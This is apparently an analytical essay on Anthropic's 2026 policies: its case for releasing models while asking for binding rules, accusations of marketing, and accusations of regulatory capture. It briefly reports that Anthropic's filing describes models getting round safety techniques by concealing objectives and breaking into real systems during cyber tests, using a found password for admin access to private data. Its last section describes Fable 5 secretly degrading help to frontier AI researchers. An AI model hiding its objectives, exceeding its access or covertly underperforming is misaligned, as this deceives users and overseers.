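Mythos Preview came six weeks after the new policy, and its success at finding software flaws made the danger much easier to demonstrate than a score on a biology test would have. This helps explain why Anthropic asked for binding rules in June rather than February. Amodei's June essay mentions the Collingridge dilemma, the idea that a technology's effects are hard to foresee until it is too late to manage them easily. According to Amodei, Mythos Preview had made the effects visible while there was still time to act, though for hacking and not for biology.

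The February policy also ties releasing models to lobbying for regulation. It applies when Anthropic judges that the risk from AI across the industry is high, but goes ahead partly because its own models add little to the risks that other companies impose anyway. Anthropic must then publish a report on what it knows about its rivals, how the comparison affected its decision, what benefits it expects, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. Anthropic had therefore written down, more than three months before the June announcements, that a company relying on this argument should also ask for rules. This is good evidence that it did not invent the argument to defend those announcements.

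### Whether the argument would excuse any release

The payoff table doesn't depend on how careful a company is, so the most reckless developer could use it as easily as Anthropic. If five companies are racing, each may be right that stopping alone would change little, but the total risk can keep growing.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that it no longer made sense to promise to stop unilaterally "if competitors are blazing ahead". *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a critical essay from June 2026, accepts this logic but objects that the company replaced the one commitment that could have prevented a release with one that documents it.

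Anthropic does set some limits. Under an appendix to the February policy, it would delay development and release if it had, or would soon have, a model that could greatly speed up research in sensitive fields, and had clear evidence that no competitor would have one soon. The delay would last until Anthropic could argue strongly that the risk of catastrophe was contained, or no longer believed it had a significant lead. If every competitor with such a model had strong protections, Anthropic would delay until its own were at least as good. Amodei also wrote in November that "we would stop" if the company ever came to believe it could not build AI safely.

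These limits narrow the excuse, but Anthropic decides for itself whether any of them applies. The company admits in the appendix that it will often lack the information to know which case it is in. Amodei promised to stop but gave no test for when that promise applies. The limits will reassure readers who trust Anthropic's judgement, while those who don't trust it have the best reason to want the outside rules the company asked for.

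Anthropic defended the release of Fable 5 by saying that the safeguards were strong enough, and it rated the remaining risk as low. If that assessment was right, the company did not need to argue that others would release something similar. Otherwise, its defence would rest mostly on that argument, which could justify releasing almost any model.

Max Tegmark, who leads the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns for stronger limits on AI, argues that AI companies cannot treat the race as beyond their control because they helped create it. Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge* reports that after the February revision he told Axios the companies had stalled regulation for years, and that the race might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law. Anthropic backed transparency laws in those years but did not ask for binding safety tests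 until June 2026. Tegmark's argument is a reason to criticise that delay, but it also supports the request.

### How long a market leader can wait

The argument is weaker for a company that is ahead of its competitors. Dave Karpf, who studies technology and politics at George Washington University, agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race. He mentioned the company's two consecutive profitable quarters and its preparations to sell shares, and asked whether the industry should be allowed to police itself.

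Anthropic's own conduct shows that it could wait for a while. It kept Mythos Preview off general sale for nine weeks before releasing Fable 5. On 30 November it announced that it had delayed pretraining its next generation of models, the main stage of building them, by at least six weeks. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reported that the company had also paused general releases of new frontier models until it had better classifiers to detect misuse. No law or accident forced the delay. Amodei said its purpose was "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety", according to Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

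Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If so, rivals will catch up soon, as the argument requires. But a company with a lead of a few months can spend some weeks on safety and still be first.

*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic's shares rose on news of the November delay, eleven days after the company listed. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*, reported a rise of about 8% in early trading. One morning's share price is weak evidence, especially as customers would not feel the effects of a training delay for months. Still, the rise seems inconsistent with the zero that the table gives a company for holding back alone.

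The collective-action argument therefore supports releasing a model like Fable 5 at some point in 2026 more than it supports releasing it on 9 June. A week before that date, Anthropic wrote that it did not yet have safeguards good enough for a general release. The case for releasing on 9 June depends on the safeguards having been ready by then, and competition adds little to that case.

### Following the rules before they are law

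People who ask for a rule are not usually obliged to follow it before it takes effect. A factory owner may want a law requiring every factory to filter its smoke, yet not buy filters while competitors go without. This is not hypocritical if buying them would put the factory out of business and leave the air as dirty as before.

That excuse covers only rules that put a company at a disadvantage when its rivals don't follow them. A long delay before each release is one such rule, since a competitor can use the time to take customers. An independent review of a company's risk report costs money and may cause some embarrassment, but it hardly gives rivals an advantage. Yet Anthropic had only METR's review of one section of its risk report when it released Fable 5, and competition does not explain why. The February policy gives another reason, describing outside review as an experiment because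 no established reviewers or procedures existed. It required a full review only for a heavily redacted report on models that could greatly accelerate research.

Anthropic later did more by itself. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) set out three steps, sorted by who would have to act. Anthropic immediately committed to the first, which gives outside evaluators continuing access much like an employee's, and asked governments to require the same of its rivals. The second, limiting the pace of AI progress, would need agreement among companies in democratic countries, some of it legally difficult without government help. The third was to try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Amodei argued that if companies slowed down together, they could do the necessary safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which in the table means moving from 1 each to 2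 each.

In November Anthropic also said that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. Parekh relayed a Reuters report that Amodei wanted the law to require 60 to 90 days. The collective-action argument predicts such a gap, because a company can do part of what it wants everyone to do without falling too far behind competitors. The argument doesn't establish that 14 days is the longest Anthropic could wait on those terms. Amodei called the period an experiment and said it might grow.

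### Amodei's argument that risk depends on how AI is built

Even a perfect argument about competition doesn't explain why a company so worried about AI builds it at all. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) answers that the danger depends on how companies develop and release AI. How easily criminals can misuse a model depends on its safeguards and how well the developer tests them. Whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully the developer trains it, how well researchers can see what is happening inside it, and whether the developer is willing, or required, to hold the model back when something looks wrong.

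If Amodei is right, a careful company can sell a kind of model that would be dangerous if a careless company sold it. Anthropic can then consistently ask for rules while releasing models, just as an aircraft maker can support safety certification while selling aircraft. Amodei also said he founded Anthropic because a company at the frontier could make its own models safer and change how its rivals behaved, in what he calls a "race to the top".

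One way this works is through hiring. When recruits join because of some responsible practice, Amodei tells them to say so to the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This is his own recollection, but it fits how quickly OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted policies like Anthropic's in the first years. He conceded that the approach has "a real tension", because it works best for the leading company, which also speeds up the whole field. In a footnote he added that it still works to some extent for a company that is not leading. This weakens one premise of the defence, since a company that slowed down and lost first place would keep some of its influence.

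In the same essay he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", since authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first and the world would lose its benefits. In June Favaro and Clark wrote that an option to pause would be good for the world. The two positions can be reconciled, because Favaro and Clark meant a pause that other countries joined and everyone could verify. But calling a pause "undesirable" goes further than anything in their paper, and makes Anthropic's conditional offer to pause look less likely to matter.

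Much of the November argument is hard to dispute, since safeguards and careful training obviously affect how dangerous a model is. Amodei's further claim that the right choices can make the risks "very small" is doubtful. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complained that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, concludes that good choices by American companies would probably not be enough without an international agreement. If Lifland is right, Anthropic can still release models and ask for rules without contradicting itself, but the US law it asked for in June would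 leave much of the danger in place.

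## The charge that the warnings are marketing

Anthropic's argument for releasing models while asking for rules could be consistent without being the real reason it does both. Its June warnings and proposals came within ten days of its IPO filing, and some critics concluded that Anthropic was talking about danger to help sell the shares.

### What reporters set side by side

The news agency Agence France-Presse (AFP) linked the warnings to the IPOs in a report that newspapers including the Daily Sabah ran on 10 and 11 June. The Star's version, *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers*, described the two companies as "sharpening their warnings" while racing to outpace each other and heading for the stock market. Each was releasing a new model roughly every four to six weeks. AFP called the moment "convenient" for talk of restraint, since both were trying to raise capital.

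Business Insider's *OpenAI and Anthropic Keep Warning About a Future They're Building* made the same comparison but included Fable 5 and Amodei's essay. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models* also described how the two companies were courting software developers. Anthropic had raised the weekly limits on Claude Code, its programming tool, by 50% until mid-July for paying subscribers, and OpenAI was giving business customers two free months of its rival tool, Codex. The article said both companies had released their strongest models in the same fortnight as the warnings, but OpenAI's, GPT-5.5, came out in late April.

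The Next Web offered two readings. The charitable one is that both companies believe the risks are real and want rules that would also bind their competitors, so they build fast, warn loudly and hope that regulation arrives in time. The other is that publishing safety research and calling for international coordination "costs nothing", and that the real commitments are the model launches and the IPOs. In that case, the warnings would protect the companies' reputations by letting them say later that they had told everyone. The Next Web guessed that the truth was somewhere in between. Neither company responded to requests for comment from The Next Web or Business Insider.

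### OpenAI's gentler warnings

OpenAI had the same financial motive as Anthropic that week but used a different tone. In their plan of 8 June, Altman and Pachocki compared AI to electricity reaching a rural American town in the 1920s. They also compared it to the car, which they said did broad good only because society introduced seatbelts, driving licences and crash tests. OpenAI's public policy agenda of 3 June also lists the principles of democratisation, empowerment and prosperity before resilience to new risks.

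OpenAI treats automated AI research as a goal. Altman and Pachocki argued that making AI safe is a hard research problem that people will need to work alongside AI systems to solve, but they added that automating everything would be "unfulfilling" and "dangerous". Anthropic also described large benefits in its paper on the subject, but dwelt more on the danger of losing control.

Altman and Pachocki wrote that they believed AI systems "may" be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research alongside its own researchers by March 2028. That is a weaker claim than the one AFP reported, which was that OpenAI had predicted recursive self-improvement by that date. AI could easily be doing a significant fraction of a laboratory's research while people still did much of the work.

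The two wanted their international body to be able to slow development because commercial and national competition are hard to escape, but they did not say what would trigger a slowdown. OpenAI has called since 2023 for a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency with the power to limit how fast AI capabilities grow.

The companies differed more on domestic rules. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, examined the blueprint for a federal law that OpenAI had published on 2 June. The law would require developers to submit to a government evaluation before release, but the evaluator could not block a model, and a company could release its model if the evaluation missed its deadline. OpenAI asked for an earlier check than Anthropic did, but a weaker penalty. An approaching IPO may help explain why both companies were talking about risk in June, but it can't explain why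 only Anthropic asked for governments to have the power to block its products.

### Whom the critics had in mind

Gary Marcus, an academic and well-known critic of AI hype, told AFP that Anthropic's and OpenAI's talk of a possible slowdown looked to him like "pre-IPO marketing, in an effort to address public backlash". He was referring to the conditional pause that Anthropic had raised on 4 June and a similar idea in OpenAI's plan. The AFP article mentions neither Fable 5 nor Amodei's essay, so it gives no sign that Marcus or the other critics in it, such as David Sacks and Yann LeCun, were reacting to the release or the proposed law.

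Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026), which was also discussing the paper on a pause, said critics had long made the broader accusation that Anthropic engaged in "doom marketing", or "hyping its own products as so good that they're bad". On the day Fable 5 was released, DW's *Why Anthropic has the edge over OpenAI in IPO race* (2026) reported that some experts suspected Amodei's caution was at least partly a marketing strategy.

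Axios came closest to applying the charge to the policy proposals. On 10 June it predicted that the proposals would bring fresh accusations that Anthropic was using frightening scenarios as "a marketing ploy", but it did not endorse those accusations.

### How a warning could help to sell shares

"Marketing" could mean at least three things here, and each predicts different behaviour.

- A warning may advertise power, since a model that frightens its own maker sounds worth buying. If so, Anthropic should stress the danger most when it addresses investors and customers.
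- A warning may reassure people who dislike AI by making the company look responsible. This is closest to what Marcus alleged. Anthropic should then play down any message that alarms people more than it reassures them.
- A warning may simply be free. Anthropic should then keep warning but avoid any commitment that loses it money or time.

None of these requires anyone to be lying, since Anthropic's leaders could fully believe the warnings and still be pleased that the warnings help the company. Evidence that they are sincere therefore answers only part of the charge, and evidence of what Anthropic gave up matters more.

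### Warnings from before the IPO

Anthropic has been concerned about catastrophic risks since at least 2023, three years before it filed to sell shares to the public. In October 2025, Amodei listed "speaking honestly about risks and benefits" as part of what the company stood for (*A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, 2025). The IPO cannot have caused warnings that came so long before it, although it may have affected when and how prominently Anthropic published the June ones.

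The early warnings count against the IPO as the motive, but much less against fundraising in general, because Anthropic has always had investors to impress. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, told DW that Anthropic had raised $127 billion since its founding, all of it privately. In his 2025 statement, Amodei went straight from honesty about risks to calling Anthropic the fastest-growing software company in history.

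Some of the messages did change as the IPO approached. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Amodei, once known for predicting huge losses of white-collar jobs, had softened those predictions and was calling AI a multiplier of output. Sam Altman of OpenAI had made a similar shift. This is consistent with the companies wanting to calm the public, but it fits poorly with the idea that fear sells, since few claims would advertise an AI model to employers better than the claim that it can do their staff's work.

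Amodei's warnings about catastrophe changed in the opposite direction. In September, a month before Anthropic's filing became public, he warned that within six to twelve months AI could be able to lead a swarm of agents that took over the entire internet. A company trying to reassure people before a share sale would hardly have given that warning then. Neither motive explains both changes.

### What caution cost

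The safeguards on Fable 5 probably cost Anthropic few sales directly, since most customers seldom notice them. But some of the biologists and security specialists who do notice them would presumably have paid well for the full model.

The 30-day data retention rule seems to have been more expensive. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) listed it among the likely reasons revenue grew by "only" 45% in the third quarter. He also blamed unpopular Opus models and an impressive rival from OpenAI, so the rule's share of the damage is unknown. But a company that wanted only to look careful could have skipped a measure that most of the public had never heard of and its business customers disliked.

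Holding back Mythos Preview for nine weeks looks like a bigger sacrifice, since Anthropic was refusing to sell its best product. But Anthropic may not have been able to make some of those sales anyway. Pedro Domingos, an emeritus professor of computer science at the University of Washington, told DW that Anthropic had stronger demand than OpenAI but less computing capacity.

Anthropic's most expensive stand was against the Pentagon. The company refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and in February President Trump said he had told all federal agencies to stop using its technology. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company has warned investors that the dispute could do "significant reputational harm" and lead customers to delay purchases or go elsewhere. This is strong evidence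 that Anthropic is willing to lose money over a principle, but weaker evidence about the June warnings, which concerned different dangers.

Asking for a law, by comparison, required little sacrifice, since Washington was not close to passing one. The $350 million Anthropic promised alongside the proposals was about 0.5% of what it had just raised from investors. The Next Web's point that words are easy to offer therefore applies fairly well to the 10 June proposals, at least as they stood that day, but not to everything Anthropic had done by then.

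Advertising a product as dangerous also risks prompting government intervention. After the government's order took both models offline on 12 June, David Linthicum, a cloud computing analyst, told Fortune (2026) that investors should have expected intervention. He argued that the government's interest is "part of the deal" when a company builds something powerful enough to scare people. Marcus (2026) also counted the order among the reasons June had gone worse for Anthropic than April and May.

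### What Anthropic told investors

A company planning an IPO in the United States must file a registration statement, Form S-1, describing its business and risks. Anthropic's became public on 26 October. It is a good test of the idea that warnings of danger work as marketing, because its main readers are investors.

People who follow IPOs had expected the dangers of AI to be an embarrassing subject for Anthropic. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* called the possible end of civilisation "a doozy of a risk factor" and parodied how lawyers might phrase it. The State of AI, a website, pointed out that Anthropic could not safely underplay the danger either, because one of the company's senior safety researchers had described it publicly. In June, Rolfes told DW that Anthropic was the better IPO story, citing its revenue and its more than 1,000 business customers that each spend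 over $1 million a year.

The risk section of Anthropic's IPO filing ran to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). Anthropic told investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that its models had become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives. It doubted that the whole insurance industry could cover the worst accidents. It also disclosed that four of its models had broken into other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. One had used a password it found to gain administrator access, changed settings and opened a person's private information. Anthropic found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks.

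Companies have to disclose such risks, so the length and bluntness of the list are weak evidence of whether Anthropic is sincere. Ortutay (2026) nevertheless writes in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* that AI's enormous risk, along with its potential, is in some ways Anthropic's main selling point, because the company courts business customers by stressing safety. In a letter to investors, the founders wrote that they had started Anthropic in large part to help the world gain AI's benefits and "avoid its dangers".

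Mowshowitz, who has followed Anthropic's statements for years, found the filing restrained. He thought the company mentioned existential risk only briefly, treated controlling AI as an ordinary technical problem, and played down its willingness to pay for safety. Mills called the same pages the "wildest IPO risk factors in history". They were judging by different standards, since Anthropic's warnings are extreme compared with those of other companies but milder than Amodei's essays.

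If Anthropic were using fear to attract investors, its warnings to them should have been at least as dramatic as its warnings to the public. Mowshowitz reads them as less dramatic, which fits better with a company that wants shareholders to see a normal business. However, careful lawyers might have written the same text whatever the motive.

Anthropic warned that a serious accident with any company's AI could bring "sweeping regulatory responses" that would hurt Anthropic's business. This is consistent with its request for rules, since laws passed in a panic could be much harsher than the ones it proposed. But the warning does show that Anthropic expects some regulation to cost it money.

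The most awkward passage for Anthropic in the filing concerns recursive self-improvement. In June its researchers gave this as a reason why the world should be able to pause. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic tells investors in the filing that recursive self-improvement is the core of its business plan and that it will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve it. Both statements fit the collective-action argument, because a company may race towards something it would rather everyone approached slowly. But people who read only the June paper would not have learned how much Anthropic's business depends on recursive self-improvement.

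The Next Web worried in June that quarterly earnings would push a listed company towards growth at any cost. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, wanted investors to ask whether Anthropic would keep the power to pause a release after missing a revenue target. Mowshowitz expects the founders to keep control through a special share, which would give outside shareholders limited influence over such decisions. Anthropic's delay to training in November suggests that it still has the power to pause, but investors seemed to welcome the delay, so it did not show what would happen if caution angered them.

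In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) called for a second prospectus for the public, complaining that the company wrote little about the risks to everyone else. The six-monthly risk reports in Anthropic's proposal would partly serve that purpose.

By November Marcus was attacking the share sale on other grounds. In *Just say no to Anthropic's IPO* (Marcus, 2026), he objected to a valuation of up to $1.4 trillion for a company that had hardly ever made a profit and had nearly $900 billion in future liabilities. A price that high suggests the warnings did not put investors off, but it is not evidence that the warnings attracted them, since fast-growing revenue would explain their interest just as well.

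### Amodei's answer

When Amodei discussed marketing in his June essay, he was answering nearly the opposite complaint. People in the AI industry had been saying that the public's dislike of AI was a PR problem and that the industry needed a more cheerful message. He rejected this "completely". He wrote that people worry because they correctly see that the risks are real, "not because AI CEOs have been insufficiently Panglossian", meaning not optimistic enough. He considered it his duty to remain open about the risks, and saw the resulting public concern as democracy working properly.

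Unlike Marcus, who thought the warnings were meant to help business, these critics thought they hurt it. The industry complaint continued in August, when Gioino (2026), in *What Anthropic’s Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry’s painful lesson*, argued that Amodei's repeated talk about AI's lack of safety was a problem. If marketing professionals consider the warnings a mistake, they are at least an unusual way to sell a product.

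Amodei returned to the subject that month in a post that Willison (2026) reproduced. He denied that he or other AI leaders were the main cause of the public's negative view of AI. He blamed a decades-old "crisis of trust" in which people suspect companies, governments and the technology industry of finding new ways to cheat them. He didn't think a "glitzy marketing campaign" would help, because most people now found even the promise that AI will cure cancer deceptive.

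The August explanation makes the charge harder for Anthropic to rebut. If people distrust technology companies that deeply, they have little reason to believe a company's warnings, and Amodei cannot persuade them just by insisting that he is sincere.

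## The charge that the rules would favour Anthropic

A company can sincerely fear its own product and still ask for rules that hurt its competitors more than itself. Political scientists use the term regulatory capture when rules end up serving the companies they govern. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, describes it as industry co-opting regulation "to prioritize private over public welfare". Rules can do that by being too weak to protect anyone or by burdening rivals, and Anthropic's accusers mostly allege the second.

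In *Against AI regulatory capture* (The Alpena News, 2026), the columnist Erick Erickson gives the example of the Civil Aeronautics Board, a former US agency that he says the airlines took over. In 40 years it never approved a new major airline on the main routes. The example is awkward for Amodei because he modelled his proposal on another aviation agency, the FAA, although the FAA decides whether aircraft are safe, while the board decided which airlines could fly where and what they could charge. Anthropic's framework would not let an agency limit the number of AI companies or make a new one apply for a licence. Capture would have to work less directly, through the cost of complying and the choice of which risks count.

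Some people who support regulation share this worry. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) called Trump a fool for saying that AI needs no rules, but did not want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

### Accusations before and after the proposal

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was President Trump's chief AI adviser at the time, made the best-known version of the charge eight months before Anthropic published its framework. On 14 October 2025 he wrote on X that the company was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He also said it was mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he thought was damaging start-ups.

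Anthropic was then asking mostly for transparency laws. Its co-founder Jack Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Nolan (2025) reported in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* that Hoffman, a technology investor, also defended the company.

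Sacks was more specific on 27 March 2026, when he said on *All-In*, the podcast he co-hosts, that Anthropic wanted a "permissioning regime" in which companies would have to ask Washington before releasing a new model or selling AI chips anywhere in the world. But MRC Free Speech America (2026), which reported the remarks approvingly, added that Sacks thought Anthropic's motive might be ideological rather than a wish to freeze out competitors. If so, he was objecting to how heavy the rules were rather than to capture.

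Both statements came before the June proposal, so neither can be a response to it.

Sacks came closer to answering the proposal in August. Gavin Baker, an investor, had said on *All-In* that people he trusted had heard Amodei predict that Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Anthropic's communications chief called this "complete and utter nonsense", and Amodei wrote a post defending the company's approach to regulation. Sacks replied that any AI regulator would be "a DMV for AI", referring to the state offices that license American drivers. Kahn (2026) reported in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* that Sacks predicted long queues of models waiting for approval, while China would accept no such constraint. This is a fair objection to Amodei's comparison with aircraft, but it doesn't apply to the framework, which would not make any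 company wait for approval.

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has a narrower complaint about regulation's effect on open models, whose weights anyone can download and run. In late 2025 Anthropic reported a cyberattack that it said AI had carried out with almost no human oversight, and a US senator responded by calling for tougher regulation. LeCun accused companies like Anthropic of using questionable studies to frighten people into rules that would disadvantage open models, according to The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*.

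LeCun repeated the charge in June 2026 at VivaTech, a technology fair in Paris. French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* quotes him as saying that such companies were "basically lobbying to essentially make open source illegal". He compared them to the authorities who resisted the printing press. TechCentral.ie's *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* (2026) reports him making the same comparison about the US government's order against Anthropic's models. He evidently disliked restrictions from either source, but wasn't commenting on any particular clause of the framework. He also has an interest in the outcome, since he is promoting a project to build an open model that many countries could share.

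Direct responses to the June text from investors, trade groups and rival laboratories are scarce. The day after the proposal, the investment firm Nazaré Ventures (2026) wrote in *AI Waves 13* that Amodei wanted an FAA-style regulator for everyone trying to build what Anthropic was building. *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, said stronger regulation would probably "entrench Anthropic while systematically undermining its competitors". Most of the other responses were online arguments. The Context's *Dario Rewrites the AI Policy Debate Around 'the Exponential'* reports that the top comment in a discussion on the programmers' forum Hacker News accused the leading company of using the state to protect its position.

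OpenAI had just published its own blueprint for mandatory government evaluations, and Amodei wrote in his June essay that Anthropic's peers were coming round to positions it had held for years. Any regulatory capture would therefore probably favour the few leading companies as a group over new entrants, which gave rival laboratories less reason to complain.

### Who would pay

Some of the costs of complying with the framework would be nearly as high for a small company as for a large one. A risk report takes about as much work whether the model has a million customers or a hundred million. A thief could do as much harm with a dangerous model's weights stolen from a small company as from a large one, so the small company needs equally good security. Large companies can spread these costs over more sales.

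No reliable estimate of the total cost of compliance exists. For illustration, the table below assumes that compliance costs each covered company $20 million a year. It also assumes that every company listed trains models above the computing threshold, and that any that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research is already covered because of its revenue. Anthropic's figure is its revenue for the third quarter of 2026, $17 billion, multiplied by four.

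| Company's annual AI revenue | Assumed cost | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | none | 0% |
| Just under $500 million | none | 0% |
| Just over $500 million | $20 million | 4% |
| $5 billion | $20 million | 0.4% |
| $68 billion (Anthropic) | $20 million | 0.03% |

As a share of revenue, compliance would cost a company just above the threshold more than 130 times what it would cost Anthropic. A company just below the threshold would even have a reason not to grow, because raising its revenue from $495 million to $505 million would bring in $10 million in sales and add $20 million in compliance costs. If compliance cost $100 million instead, a company just above the threshold would spend a fifth of its revenue on it, while Anthropic would still spend only about 0.15%.

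The table also shows that a start-up building products on someone else's model would have no obligations, because it does not train a model of the required size. A company that does train such a model would also be exempt if it earns less than $500 million and spends less than $1 billion on AI research. Sacks's description of rules that crush start-ups therefore doesn't fit this proposal. Mid-sized challengers have the most to fear. There are fewer of them than start-ups, but they are more likely to become serious competitors.

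Under the spending test, even a laboratory with no sales would be covered once it spent more than $1 billion a year on research. $20 million would be 2% of that budget, which would be unwelcome but would hardly stop a company able to raise a billion dollars.

The changes from earlier rules are mixed evidence for the charge. Keeping the $100 million revenue cutoff that Anthropic had earlier given as an example would have burdened smaller competitors more. But the computing threshold of 10^25 FLOP is a tenth of the one in California's SB 53, so it would cover models trained with less computing power. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of nine sets of rules and proposals, found that US bills often use a high computing threshold, while the European Union uses a lower one and also lets officials designate smaller models. Anthropic combined something like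 the European computing test with an American exemption for smaller firms.

Amodei's main answer to the capture charge, written in August, was that Anthropic tries "very hard" to make proposals that slow the leading companies and help smaller ones. He pointed to their exemptions for companies with low revenue or modest spending on training. His answer is accurate for companies below those thresholds but less persuasive for those just above them, which are not exempt even though they too are smaller than Anthropic.

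Kahn, Fortune's AI editor, accepts that large companies find compliance easier but does not consider this a decisive objection. He argues that San Francisco's food rules probably favour restaurant chains over family businesses, but that the city still has more than 3,000 restaurants and the public is better off with the rules. The comparison supports having some rules, but it is weaker for AI. Training a leading model costs so much that few companies can compete, so losing one challenger would matter more than it would among 3,000 restaurants.

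Shared funding could reduce the problem. Anthropic suggested a common industry fund for evaluators. If contributions rose with revenue, the mid-sized company would no longer pay as much as Anthropic for its reviews, though it would still have to pay for its own security. The framework doesn't specify who would contribute or how much.

### Rules that resemble Anthropic's own

Anthropic already does much of what the framework would require, including risk reports, system cards and tests by outsiders. Its own policy also requires it to publish an updated analysis whenever a model is significantly more capable than those it has already assessed. The framework would make rivals adopt much the same documents and schedule, while Anthropic would mainly have to add the full outside review it lacked in June.

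This resemblance gives Anthropic a head start, but it is weak evidence of regulatory capture. CSIS found that states passed modest laws on advanced AI that mirrored what companies were already doing, while stricter bills failed. Legislators who want rules that companies can follow will probably copy something a company has already tried. The framework also lets each company write its own safety framework and choose its own tests, so OpenAI or Google would not have to use Anthropic's methods.

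Evaluators could still favour Anthropic's methods. Few organisations can do this work, and those that learned it by reviewing Anthropic's reports might come to treat those reports as the normal way to make a safety case. A rival with different but equally good methods would then have to do more to justify them. An agency could limit this by consulting several companies and then publishing standards for evaluators.

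Anthropic also asked for mandatory outside evaluation. CSIS reports that legislators removed this requirement from New York's RAISE Act after fierce opposition, and that they added it to California's SB 53 but later took it out. Illinois kept it. A company that wanted only to write its current practice into law need not have asked for it.

### Open-weight models

LeCun's claim that Anthropic wants to make open source illegal overstates what the framework proposes. The section on developers' duties never mentions open-weight models, and a publisher of such models that fell below the thresholds would be exempt. The Context argued that most open-weight publishers could not afford mandatory testing and protection of their weights, but it did not consider how many of them the revenue and spending thresholds would exempt.

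At the highest levels of ability, though, the rules would be much harder on open models. The agency could act if an evaluator found that a model posed a significant risk of catastrophe "as deployed", even with its safeguards working. Fable 5 relies on separate classifiers that run on computers Anthropic controls, backed by 30 days of records. Someone who downloads a model's weights can run it without the classifiers. An evaluator could therefore find one model acceptable behind Anthropic's safeguards but consider an equally capable model too dangerous to publish.

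The remedies are also hard to apply to open models. In extreme cases the agency could make a company restrict a model already in use. Anthropic could do that by switching off access, but a company that has published its model's weights cannot take back the copies others have downloaded.

The same facts are good reasons for the rule. Anthropic concluded in the system card that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced groups seeking chemical or biological weapons. If that is right, publishing the weights of an equally capable model would be dangerous no matter who profited from a ban. LeCun's better argument is that Anthropic overestimates such dangers. He compared them to the spam and scams that came with email, which people learned to deal with.

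A US law might also miss many of the models LeCun wants to protect. In the VivaTech interview, the journalist Steven Levy told him that Meta had pulled back and that the leading open models now came from Chinese laboratories. The framework's enforcement section does not explain how an American agency would act against a developer in China. Amodei said in August that he wanted rules to "leave room for open-weights models" while dealing with their particular risks, but did not explain how a publisher could show that a very capable open model was safe.

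A less noticed provision would more clearly help the leading companies. Anthropic wanted channels for covered developers to report distillation to the government and to one another. The safety reason is that a distilled copy may have the original's abilities without its safeguards. But distillation is also a cheap way for a rival to catch up, and the channels would help the largest developers stop it together.

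### How Fable 5 treated AI researchers

The best concrete evidence for the charge was a restriction in Fable 5 itself. Anthropic described openly announced safeguards at length in its 319-page system card, but in one paragraph it disclosed that the model would secretly give weaker help to people working on the most advanced AI. The restriction covered work on pretraining systems, the networks of machines used for training, and the design of AI chips. Anthropic later replaced the paragraph's wording, but Willison (2026) preserved the original.

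Requests about hacking or biology went to a different model, and users could see this. Fable 5 would still answer requests about AI development, but Anthropic would make the answers worse without telling the user. The card listed three ways to do this: changing the request before it reaches the model, adjusting the model's internal activity while it works, and using a version with a small amount of extra training. Anthropic estimated that the restriction would affect about 0.03% of traffic, mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

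The small numbers are not very reassuring, because the organisations that build advanced AI are a tiny share of customers. Evans (2026), a technology analyst, also pointed out that the restriction could be broad in practice, depending on what the system classified as "frontier" work. Many companies now build their own AI systems, and a programmer who received bad code would not know whether the model had made a mistake or Anthropic had weakened it.

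Researchers protested within hours. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported criticism from people who often disagree with one another about AI safety:

- Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the policy "appalling" and thought it showed Anthropic to be against science and therefore against safety.
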